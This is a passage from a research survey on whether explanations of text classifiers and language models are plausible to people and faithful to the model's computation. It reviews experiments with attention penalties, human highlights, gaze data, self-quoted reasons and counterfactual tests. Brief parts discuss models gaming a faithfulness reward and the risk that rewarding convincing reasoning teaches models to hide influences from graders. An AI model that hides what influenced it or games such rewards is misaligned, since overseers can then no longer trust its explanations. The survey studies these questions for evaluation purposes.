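| What changes | Overlap of the trained scores with human data | Overlap of other methods' scores | Effect of deleting the human-marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies more on the marked words | rises | rises | grows |
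| Only the trained scores change | rises | stays the same | stays the same |
| Nothing changes | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same |

If training makes the model rely on the words that people marked, an explanation that lists those words becomes more plausible and more faithful. If training changes only the scores, the explanation becomes more plausible but less faithful. The trained scores overlap with the marked words equally in both cases, so researchers need at least one of the other two measurements to tell the cases apart.

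In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) compared the trained scores with others that the penalty did not target. They trained each version of a model related to RoBERTa 15 times on film-review sentences. The first four columns of numbers show agreement with human highlights, measured as the area under a curve, where 50 is chance level. DecompX splits the vectors in every layer into contributions from the input words.

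| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient×Input | DecompX | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 93.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 93.6 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 90.8 |

The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled that score's agreement with people and left the other three scores almost unchanged. In a breakdown by layer, only the top layer's attention changed. The penalty on rollout, which combines attention from all layers, had almost no effect on any score.

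For the last row, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted penalty with a constraint. They minimised the task loss while keeping $L_{\text{expl}}$ close to the lowest value they could reach by training on it alone. All the scores moved towards the human highlights, but F1 fell by about two points. It also fell on four other sets of reviews, for example from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp. Rollout and DecompX cover the whole network, so it is harder to improve them without changing what the model relies on. The lower performance is unsurprising because classifiers often need words that people leave unmarked.

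Better classification doesn't show that a model relies more on the marked words. With the penalty on last-layer attention, the average F1 on long film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, and the averages for the other unfamiliar reviews also rose slightly. Ferreira and colleagues found that some ordinary training runs do badly on unfamiliar reviews, and that the penalty makes such runs less common. The penalty apparently does this without making the model rely more on the marked words.

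Their evidence about reliance is indirect, because they compared importance scores and did not delete the marked words. Another score, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with the attention penalty, so the methods don't agree perfectly. The study also covers only one model and one task, and its highlights were derived by an algorithm from phrase ratings. But the trained score reached 78.6 while most of the others did not change, and this contrast is large enough to make any study that reports only the trained score unconvincing.

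### Early experiments with highlights

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to compare explanations from two CNNs that classified film reviews. Both models represented a review as a weighted sum of sentence vectors. One learned the weights from the labels alone, and the other learned them from human highlights in 1,800 training reviews. Each explanation consisted of the three sentences with the largest weights.

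Workers on Mechanical Turk saw both explanations for 166 test reviews that the models had classified correctly. They preferred the highlight-trained model's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the other model's for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. Accuracy on 200 test reviews was 90.0% with highlights and 88.5% without, a difference of three reviews, and Strout and colleagues had picked the best of several runs for each model.

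These experiments didn't test faithfulness. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016), which introduced the highlight-trained model, argues that the sentences the model weights most heavily are by construction the ones it relied on most. This is more credible than the same claim about a transformer, because each sentence vector contains information from only one sentence. But a sentence's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight, so a plot summary with a large weight might hardly affect the output. Deleting the top sentences would have shown how much the model relied on them.

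When both models were wrong, the highlight-trained model tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other model picked more sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues had too few cases to draw a conclusion, but the pattern deserves a follow-up. If it is real, training on highlights removed a warning that might have helped readers notice mistakes.

Mathew and colleagues measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They found that models with good classification scores did not do well on plausibility or faithfulness, and that training on highlights reduced bias towards the groups mentioned in the posts. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) later reported a comparison in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, where highlight training in *HateXplain* improved classification and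 comprehensiveness but made sufficiency worse. Whether the explanations became more faithful therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Faithfulness as part of the objective

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained for both properties at once. Their system consists of a task model, which predicts the label, and an extractor, which gives each word an importance score. The objective is

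$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

$L_{\text{plaus}}$ penalises the extractor for departing from human highlights. $L_{\text{comp}}$ is high if the task model can still predict the label without the extractor's top words, and $L_{\text{suff}}$ is high if the model can't predict the label from those words alone. Developers can set the three $\alpha$ values to choose how much each property counts.

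Training on the two faithfulness terms can't directly change which words rank highest, so it changes the task model instead. If the extractor is a separate network, it learns only to reproduce human highlights, and the task model learns to depend on the words the extractor selects. This reverses the usual order, in which an explanation has to fit a finished model.

The table gives results on film-review sentences. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve against human highlights.

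| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary training* | | | | |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | – | 93.8 |
| *Training with the faithfulness terms* | | | | |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0 |
| Random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 | 44.9 | 94.1 |
| Human highlights | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8 |
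| Words people left unmarked | 0.242 | 0.357 | 20.5 | 93.5 |
| *Training with all terms* | | | | |
| Extractor as a separate network | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Extractor sharing the task model's layers | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

The extractors did much better than Integrated Gradients with ordinary training on both faithfulness tests, and they agreed well with people with almost no loss of accuracy. Taken at face value, the results show no conflict between plausibility and faithfulness.

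The row for unmarked words is a reason for caution, because training on a removal test can evidently raise comprehensiveness even for words that are poor evidence for the label. Chan and colleagues trained one model to depend on the words that people had not marked. The comprehensiveness of those words was 0.242, twice the figure for Integrated Gradients with ordinary training and about the same as for the human highlights. Even random scores reached 0.171. The model may have learned to depend on the words' meaning, or just to lose confidence when words are missing, as the manipulated classifiers of Hsia and colleagues did. The sufficiency gap better distinguishes unmarked words (0.357) from human highlights (0.249). But Chan and colleagues used the same two tests for training and evaluation, so an independent test, such as a planted cue, would be more convincing.

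They report one trade-off within their own system. Enlarging the part of the extractor that computes the scores slightly increased plausibility, measured as agreement with people, from 82.6 to 83.8 and then 84.5, but it also widened the sufficiency gap from 0.113 to 0.144 and then 0.154. Comprehensiveness showed no clear trend (0.302, 0.323 and 0.295), so the trade-off appears in only one of the two faithfulness tests.

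Their main result is a 32.9% improvement over the strongest earlier methods across five datasets. To calculate this figure, they rescaled every measure so that the worst method in the comparison scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged over plausibility, faithfulness and task performance. The figure therefore depends on which methods are in the comparison.

A user study shows how plausible highlights can mislead. Five annotators saw 50 sentences with highlights and guessed which label each model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time with highlights from the separate extractor, but only 41.2% of the time with those from a select-predict model that had also trained on human highlights. That model's highlights agreed well with human ones, but its labels were often wrong, so annotators guessed the label that the highlights supported. Annotators who saw no highlights guessed the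 sentence's correct label 92.0% of the time. This result raises doubts about how much the highlights helped, although guessing the correct label isn't quite the same task as guessing a model's output.

### Training on highlights as short texts

Resck and colleagues left importance scores out of the training objective altogether. Alongside the task loss, they trained the classifier to respond more strongly to a human highlight than to random words from the same text. For the correct label, let $g(H)$ be the logit when the model reads only the human highlight and $g(R_j)$ the logit when it reads a random selection of words. The extra loss for one text is

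$$L_{\text{highlight}} = -\ln \frac{e^{g(H)}}{e^{g(H)} + \sum_j e^{g(R_j)}}$$

If the model gives "acting superb" a logit of 1 and two random selections a logit of 0 each, this loss is 0.55. Raising the highlight's logit to 2 lowers the loss to 0.24.

They then varied the two loss weights, which always added up to 1, using an optimisation method to cover the range of possible compromises. This gave 30 classifiers based on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, for hateful and normal posts from *HateXplain*. LIME provided the explanations. The table shows changes relative to ordinary training for the compromises that Resck and colleagues selected. Accuracy and agreement are in percentage points, and a fall in the sufficiency gap is an improvement.

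| Data and model | Accuracy | Agreement | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Posts, word-frequency model | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Most gains in plausibility and most losses in accuracy were small. The exception was the word-frequency model on the posts, which gained seven points of agreement and lost more than nine points of accuracy. Resck and colleagues chose the compromises using results on the test data, so gains of about one point are probably somewhat optimistic. The average for DistilBERT on the posts includes many explanations that could not improve because they already matched the human highlights perfectly. Without those, agreement rose by 3.3 points.

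This method avoids the main problem with attention penalties. LIME isn't used in training, so its scores can change only if the classifier's outputs change. Resck and colleagues therefore reject Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to pursuing plausibility, saying that they change the model's decisions and never adjust the explanation method to persuade anyone. This is a good answer to the charge of training an explainer to deceive, but it doesn't show that the new explanations are faithful.

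The faithfulness results are mixed. In most cases, removing LIME's top words hurt the classifier's predictions slightly less than before, though it should have hurt them more if the classifier relied more on the marked words and LIME found them. The sufficiency gap improved much more, but some of that improvement may come from training on short fragments, because the extra loss uses isolated highlights that resemble the sufficiency test's inputs. Resck and colleagues also trained only the final classification layer of the language models, which limits how much they could change what those models rely on.

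In a direct comparison using BERT and all three labels, neither training on highlights as short texts nor the attention penalty from *HateXplain* was better overall. Training on highlights gave higher agreement (73.0 vs. 72.0) but lower accuracy (66.5% vs. 67.5%) and lower comprehensiveness (0.40 vs. 0.53).

### Whether good highlights make better training data

Kamp and colleagues tested whether highlights that contain all the evidence for a label are the most useful for training. They applied an attention penalty to the last layer of BERT, ModernBERT and two left-to-right models (Pythia and GPT-Neo). Their six datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, arguments, relations between sentences, names and grammatical phrases, and they split some of these to make 14 tasks. They trained each model three times per task.

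The penalty raised the average F1 score on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 cases, about as many as one would expect if the penalty had no effect. BERT's gains were mostly consistent across runs, but GPT-Neo's never were. The clearest benefit was for BERT on arguments about topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

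Training on highlights with a small sufficiency gap did not reliably help more than training on those with a large one. Across datasets, the correlation between the gap and the benefit of training was −0.49 for BERT, which is the expected direction but far from significant with six datasets (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. On the tasks where the penalty helped most, it improved predictions mainly on texts with a large gap, except for ModernBERT. This supports Kamp and colleagues' view that the gap reflects the effect of the unmarked context, and makes the gap a poor guide to which highlights are worth training on.

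They also compared two ways of combining highlights on the hate-speech data. Keeping every word that any annotator had marked usually led to better classification than keeping only the words that all of them had marked, which made a sparser target. Kamp and colleagues calculated the sufficiency gap only for human highlights and did not test whether explanations of the trained models were faithful, so their results can't show which of the improved models had come to rely on the marked words.

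*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* examines whether highlights are worth the effort of collecting them. A classifier sorts cancer pathology reports by the organ where the cancer began, with 69 possible sites. Specialists had marked supporting passages in many of the reports. The researchers added these passages to the training data as separate short texts, because using them as attention targets or word labels had worked less well in preliminary tests. As a control, they added the same number of new labelled reports.

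| Model and measure | Reports only | With 96,679 highlights | With 96,679 more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, accuracy | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.903 |
| Standard model, F1 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.611 |
| Phrase-attention model, accuracy | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| Phrase-attention model, F1 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Additional reports helped more than highlights on every measure. The comparison is somewhat unequal because a report averages almost 600 words and a highlight about 14, and the two may not cost the same to produce. Still, on this evidence, a hospital that only wants better accuracy has little reason to collect highlights. Filtering out highlights with poor sufficiency gave inconsistent results, as one would expect from Kamp and colleagues' findings.

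Explanations improved only slightly compared with training on more reports. The study measured how much of the human highlight the model's explanation covered, which is a form of plausibility. It used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to assess the human highlights, so the improvement doesn't show that the models' own explanations became more faithful.

### Gaze as a training signal

*Sequence Classification with Human Attention* (Barrett et al., 2018) was an early attempt to use gaze data to guide the attention of recurrent networks. Barrett and colleagues wanted to improve classification rather than make explanations more faithful. The method is the same as for highlights, except that each word's share of the reading time replaces the human marks. Gaze is much less sparse than highlights, so a model that copied it closely would have to spread its attention over most of the sentence.

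Later results have been less encouraging. In a 2024 study described by Kamp and colleagues, Kozlova and colleagues used eye-tracking data to guide models that work out what a Russian pronoun refers to. They tried guiding the first layer, the last layer and the layer whose attention agreed best with gaze, and mostly found no improvement in task performance, which is not a measure of faithfulness.

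Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, found a more successful use for gaze, in models that read images as well as text. They recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects and searched pictures. They gave a large model each image, question and list of fixations, and it wrote out reasoning steps, each with a location in the image. They then trained a smaller model on this output, and trained it further without gaze data by rewarding correct answers.

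Researchers compared several ways of using the fixations. Gaze match measures how much better the model's locations predict where people looked than an even spread over the image would. A value of 1 bit means that people's fixations were typically twice as likely under the model's prediction as under an even spread. Two halves of the human data match each other at 1.97 bits.

| Use of gaze in the written steps | Accuracy (%) | Gaze match (bits) | Accuracy after second round (%) | Gaze match after second round (bits) |
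|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, from another trial | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Fixations as a loose guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

Copying people's gaze in full gave the best gaze match after the first round, but accuracy was eight points lower than with no gaze and no higher than when copying gaze from an unrelated trial. People look back at things they have forgotten and check places that turn out to be irrelevant, and a model may gain nothing from repeating this. The loose guide, which let the large model skip fixations and add its own locations, avoided this drop in accuracy. By the end, it had the best gaze match but the same accuracy as training without gaze, so the lasting benefit was plausibility.

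Sarch and colleagues also found that, with the loose guide, the model's statements about the image more reliably matched the locations it gave. This shows that the statements describe the image better, but not that the answer depended on those locations. Sarch and colleagues note that their gaze measure does not capture the model's internal attention. One could test faithfulness by covering the reported locations and checking whether the answer changes more often than when other parts are covered.

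## Studies of explanations that models write themselves

Users of a chat model can ask it why it gave an answer, without a separate explanation method. The reply is more text from the same model and isn't guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings makes such replies plausible rather than faithful. Self-explanations are easiest to check when the model quotes words from the input as the reasons for its answer. Researchers can compare these words with human highlights and mask them, as with any other highlight.

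### Asking models to quote their reasons

Brandl and Eberle asked four models with no special training for the tasks to classify texts and, when the answer was right, to quote the words that supported it. The texts were film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and English news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. For comparison, Brandl and Eberle computed importance scores with layer-wise relevance propagation and kept as many top-scoring words as people had marked.

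The first version of *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (2024) reports that quotations were more plausible than relevance propagation. On the English film reviews, three of the four models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, and Mixtral at 0.32 to 0.35. For relevance propagation, kappa was mostly close to zero.

The models needed a length limit to do this well. In initial experiments without one, the quotations covered about 80% of the words, while people had marked about 30%. If such a quotation includes every word that people marked, its kappa is only 0.19, but its token F1 is 0.55. Different groups of human annotators reach an F1 of 0.5 to 0.6 with each other on these reviews, so the problem would be hard to detect from F1 alone. Brandl and Eberle therefore gave the models a maximum for each sentence, based on the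 number of words people had marked. The models followed it only roughly. Mixtral quoted 14% of the words where people had marked 29%, and at those lengths kappa can't exceed about 0.57, even if people marked every quoted word.

Quotations from the news articles had no length limit, and agreement was lower, with kappa ranging from 0.06 to 0.16 for "abuse of vulnerability" and from 0.24 to 0.44 for "physical and sexual violence". Longer quotations explain some of this. For abuse of vulnerability, Llama 3 quoted 23% of the text and people marked 5%, which caps kappa at about 0.30. The task matters too, since articles usually describe violence explicitly, while a reader may have to infer that an employer exploited someone's vulnerability. The models classified 90% of articles correctly for violence, but only 39% to 65% for vulnerability.

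To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the words from each source and measured the probability of the correct answer. Human highlights, quotations and relevance propagation did about equally well, and the best source varied with the model and the task. Masking the words from relevance propagation often had little effect. They found that the tokens with the highest relevance were typically in the task instructions, such as the definition of a label. The instructions are part of a chat model's input, so a faithful explanation of its answer may have to include them, although no human highlight does.

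The latest version, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, replaces Llama 2 and Mixtral with Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and adds a dataset of climate claims. Its abstract now reports that agreement with people depends on the task and the length of the text, and no longer claims that quotations agree with people better than relevance propagation does. The new version also finds that relevance propagation often marks formatting tokens and is less faithful for the first few words in the ranking.

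That last comparison isn't quite fair, because the quotations had an advantage in the part of the test where relevance propagation did worse. A quotation is a set of words without an order, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words in human and model highlights by their measured effect on the output. They ordered the words from relevance propagation by its own scores. In the example from the start of this report, the human highlight {acting, superb} would begin with "superb", because removing that word has the larger effect. Relevance propagation would put "superb" first only if it gave that word the highest score.

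### A comparison that favours importance scores

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They compared quotations with attention weights, plain gradients and Gradient×Input on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of about 100 short biographies that the models sort by medical occupation. Like Brandl and Eberle, they told the models how many words people had marked. But they kept the texts that the models got wrong, and they tested three open models before and after fine-tuning on each task.

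Fine-tuning matters because some models barely used the text without it. On e-SNLI, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input, Mistral and Llama 2 didn't change any of their labels. The faithful explanation of such an answer is that no word in the text mattered, so a test that removes highlighted words can't rank one set of highlights above another. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this problem explains earlier findings that the faithfulness of self-explanations varies with the model and the task.

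The table shows results after fine-tuning, in per cent. Agreement is token F1 with human highlights. The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when the highlighted words are masked, so higher is better.

| Dataset and model | Quotation, agreement | Gradient×Input, agreement | Quotation, flips | Gradient×Input, flips | Random words, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 35.3 | 42.7 | 16.3 | 41.3 | 27.0 |
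| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 26.7 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 30.0 | 49.2 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 26.5 | 39.2 | 7.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 20.4 | 38.1 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 3 | 32.6 | 36.3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Biographies, Mistral | 45.0 | 45.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 50.5 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

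Gradient×Input has the higher flip rate in all nine rows. On e-SNLI, the words quoted by Mistral and Llama 3 had a lower flip rate than random words. This may be partly because the models followed instructions poorly, not because they gave a false account of their answers. They sometimes quoted the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text. Fayyaz and colleagues never masked more than the requested number, so when a model quoted too few usable words, they masked fewer words than in the random baseline.

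For Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the biographies, quotations agree with people much better than Gradient×Input does and have slightly lower flip rates. A trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness would produce this pattern, but the difference in flip rates for Llama 3 amounts to three texts. On e-SNLI, Gradient×Input does better than quotations on both measures. In eight of the nine cases, masking the human highlights changed the label at least as often as masking any method's words. These fine-tuned models therefore depended heavily on words that people consider important, and when a model does so, a method can be both plausible and faithful.

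For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, fine-tuning raised the agreement of Gradient×Input with people from 44.6 to 49.2 but lowered that of the quotations from 43.1 to 30.0. The model became better at classifying sentence pairs but apparently worse at explaining its labels. This is a reason to doubt that a model's skill at a task carries over to its account of how it does the task.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Fayyaz and colleagues' study, quotations had the highest agreement with people on the biographies for all three open models before fine-tuning. The biographies were also the only texts that these models already classified well, with accuracies of 83% to 90%. Brandl and Eberle used film reviews, which were also easy for their models, and requested quotations only for correct answers. On e-SNLI and FEVER, Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement by asking for reasons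 for the correct label, so a model that had not been fine-tuned often had to justify an answer it had not chosen.

The studies also compared quotations with different methods. Brandl and Eberle applied relevance propagation to the whole prompt, and the results hardly agreed with human judgements, so it was easy for quotations to score higher. Fayyaz and colleagues used gradients, which agreed with people more closely. The evidence suggests that quotations from an ordinary chat model are fairly plausible when the task is easy for the model. It is still unclear whether they are more faithful than importance scores, because the study that favours importance scores relies mainly on fine-tuned models, and few people who use a chat model have fine-tuned it.

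### Explanations in English of texts in other languages

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, tested how asking a model to explain its answers in English affects the words it quotes from text in other languages. A company that receives messages in many languages may want such explanations. They machine-translated e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and gave the texts to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. In one reply, the model chose a label, copied one to three short passages from the text without translating them, and wrote a brief explanation in either the language of the text or English. English texts with English explanations served as a reference.

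They counted labels instead of measuring probabilities. Comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the copied passages are masked. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when only those passages remain, so a higher score is better, unlike with the sufficiency gap. The table gives some of the results for Qwen, with the score for explanations in the original language first and for English explanations second.

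| Task and language | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| e-SNLI, Bengali | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.375 → 0.507 |
| FEVER, Hindi | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| FEVER, Chinese | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.124 → 0.389 | 0.255 → 0.198 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | 0.668 → 0.613 | 0.274 → 0.332 | 0.359 → 0.280 |

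Banerjee and colleagues made 24 comparisons across four languages, three tasks and two models. With English explanations, comprehensiveness fell in all 24, significantly in 19, while accuracy never changed by more than 0.01. Overlap with human highlights rose in 16 comparisons and fell in eight. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, except for hate speech, where overlap rose in only four of eight comparisons. Even overall, the evidence for a gain in plausibility is weak, since 24 coin tosses would give 16 or more heads about 8% of the time. The human data for e-SNLI are also unusual, because nobody marked words in the translated texts. Banerjee and colleagues instead translated people's written explanations and looked for phrases that also occurred in the text.

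Sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons. This would normally count as a gain in faithfulness, but Banerjee and colleagues interpret it as a loss. They argue that when sufficiency rises and comprehensiveness falls, the model is quoting a summary that could justify the label but isn't what the label depended on. Another possibility is that the text is redundant, as in the earlier review, where either "great" or "liked" was enough for a positive label. Quoting only "great" would give an incomplete but not invented account of that classifier. On the standard reading, English explanations did better on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness.

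Banerjee and colleagues did not control for the length of explanations. The prompt asks for one to three short passages, so a model can quote two passages when it explains in Hindi and one when it explains in English. In their example, a Hindi text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the model must decide whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking both changed the label. When it explained in English, it quoted only the rain, and masking that left the label unchanged. Masking two pieces of evidence usually affects a prediction more than masking one, so length could account for the difference. The example is meant to show that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, yet the English explanation also overlapped less with the human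 highlight than the Hindi one did (0.50 versus 0.67).

Shorter quotations can't be the whole explanation, because keeping fewer words should also lower sufficiency. Both results would make sense if the model had become less sensitive to missing words in general. If the instruction to explain in English was still in the prompt when the model was given the masked text, it may have made the model keep its first label more often, whichever words were missing. Comprehensiveness would then fall and sufficiency would rise even if the quoted words were the same. Masking random passages of equal length in both conditions would test this.

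The drop in comprehensiveness doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. For Hindi e-SNLI with Qwen, the drop was 0.258, while the scores varied by only about 0.03 across five paraphrased prompts. Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking explanations in the language of the input and treating English ones as summaries. This advice is sensible whatever causes the drop, because someone who reads only the English explanation can't easily tell that the quoted evidence has changed.

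### Counterfactual tests of free-text explanations

A free-text explanation may not quote any words from the input, so there is often nothing to mask. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter instead inserts a word or phrase into the input, checks whether the model's answer changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model is asked why and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the experimenter changes the text to "Jordan secretly stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The insertion is the only difference, so it must have caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

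Early versions of the test used only cases where the answer changed, and measured how often the explanation mentioned the insertion. A model could therefore get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues fixed this in 2024 with the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which also includes cases where the answer stays the same. Phi-CCT, their 2025 version, records only whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion, so every case falls into one of four groups.

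| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | $a$ | $b$ |
| Answer stays the same | $c$ | $d$ |

The score is the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose an insertion changes the model's answer in 100 cases and leaves it the same in 100 others. If the explanation mentions the insertion in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, the score is 0.41. A perfect score is 1, and a model that mentions the insertion equally often in both groups scores 0. The measure therefore penalises explanations that include everything, so it favours some sparsity.

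These tests avoid masked text, but the inserted words can also make the text unnatural. Cheah and colleagues choose random words by grammatical rules and use a language model to discard the least natural results, yet their examples still include "tutorially" and "smilingly". The tests also cover only the inserted words, so an explanation can mention "secretly" and misreport everything else that influenced the answer. Similarly, a method that finds a planted cue may still misjudge how much each ordinary word mattered.

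### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues turned the test into a training objective for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They altered each question by inserting either random words or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." In half of the examples, the insertion changed the model's answer. For each altered question, the model wrote 16 explanations of its answer. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

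The table gives Phi-CCT scores. The models were trained on the familiar tasks, which are e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. The new tasks are two other datasets of common-sense questions.

| Test | Model | Before training | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, familiar tasks | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
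| Opinions, familiar tasks | Llama | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.607 |
| Random words, new tasks | Llama | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| | Qwen | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Opinions, new tasks | Llama | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.246 |
| | Qwen | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.691 |

On familiar tasks, training worked well for the kind of insertion it used. Llama's score for opinions rose from nearly zero to 0.664. If the model made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.664 would mean it mentioned or omitted the opinion correctly in 83% of cases. Training on opinions also carried over to new tasks, fully for Qwen and partly for Llama, but training on random words hardly did.

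Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to others, and the paper is inconsistent about where transfer occurred. The text says that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and treats this as evidence that the model learned a general rule about disclosing influences. The results table instead gives 0.057 for that case, and 0.178 for training on opinions and testing on random words. If the table is right, training on random words taught the model almost nothing about disclosing opinions, and the argument for a general rule loses its support.

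A simpler strategy could explain the high scores for opinions. The suggested answer is always wrong, so the suggestion probably influenced the model only if the model gave that answer. Both the suggestion and the model's answer are in its input when it writes the explanation, so it can score well by mentioning the teacher whenever the two match. The resulting explanation is still useful to a reader, but an outsider could have written it without knowing how the model works. This strategy doesn't work for random words, which may be why that training carried over less well.

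Poor explanations can also earn the full reward. In one example, a question asked what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" changed a model's answer to say that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training on random words, one model explained this answer by saying that Remy would want to be concise, "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word, but it doesn't mention that the word affected the answer, and it contradicts the answer it is supposed to explain.

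Cheah and colleagues looked for other ways models might exploit the reward. They found no sign that the models copied more of the question to mention the right word. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations give fewer opportunities for a false mention, but they may leave out context a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure plausibility, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain in faithfulness made the explanations less convincing.

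Another uncertainty is that they checked only once, before training, which insertions changed the answer. Training may change a model's answers, so some of the rewards may have been out of date. They acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the model's answers shifting to match the old records, rather than from better disclosure.

They also trained models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. This worked for the kind of insertion seen in training. For example, Qwen's answers about random words reached a correlation of 0.552 with the truth. But when these models had to explain an answer, they usually failed to mention influences they could identify when asked directly, so reporting an influence in an explanation apparently requires separate training.

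Rewarding a model for convincing reasoning could teach it to hide influences that graders would penalize. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

### Evidence that the two properties can rise together

In some studies of free-text explanations, plausibility and faithfulness do not conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal vectors with vectors from another run and measures the effect on the output. The paper compares the parts of the model that mattered for an answer with those that mattered for its explanation, and counts an explanation as more faithful when the two are more alike. By this measure, plausibility and faithfulness were positively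 correlated.

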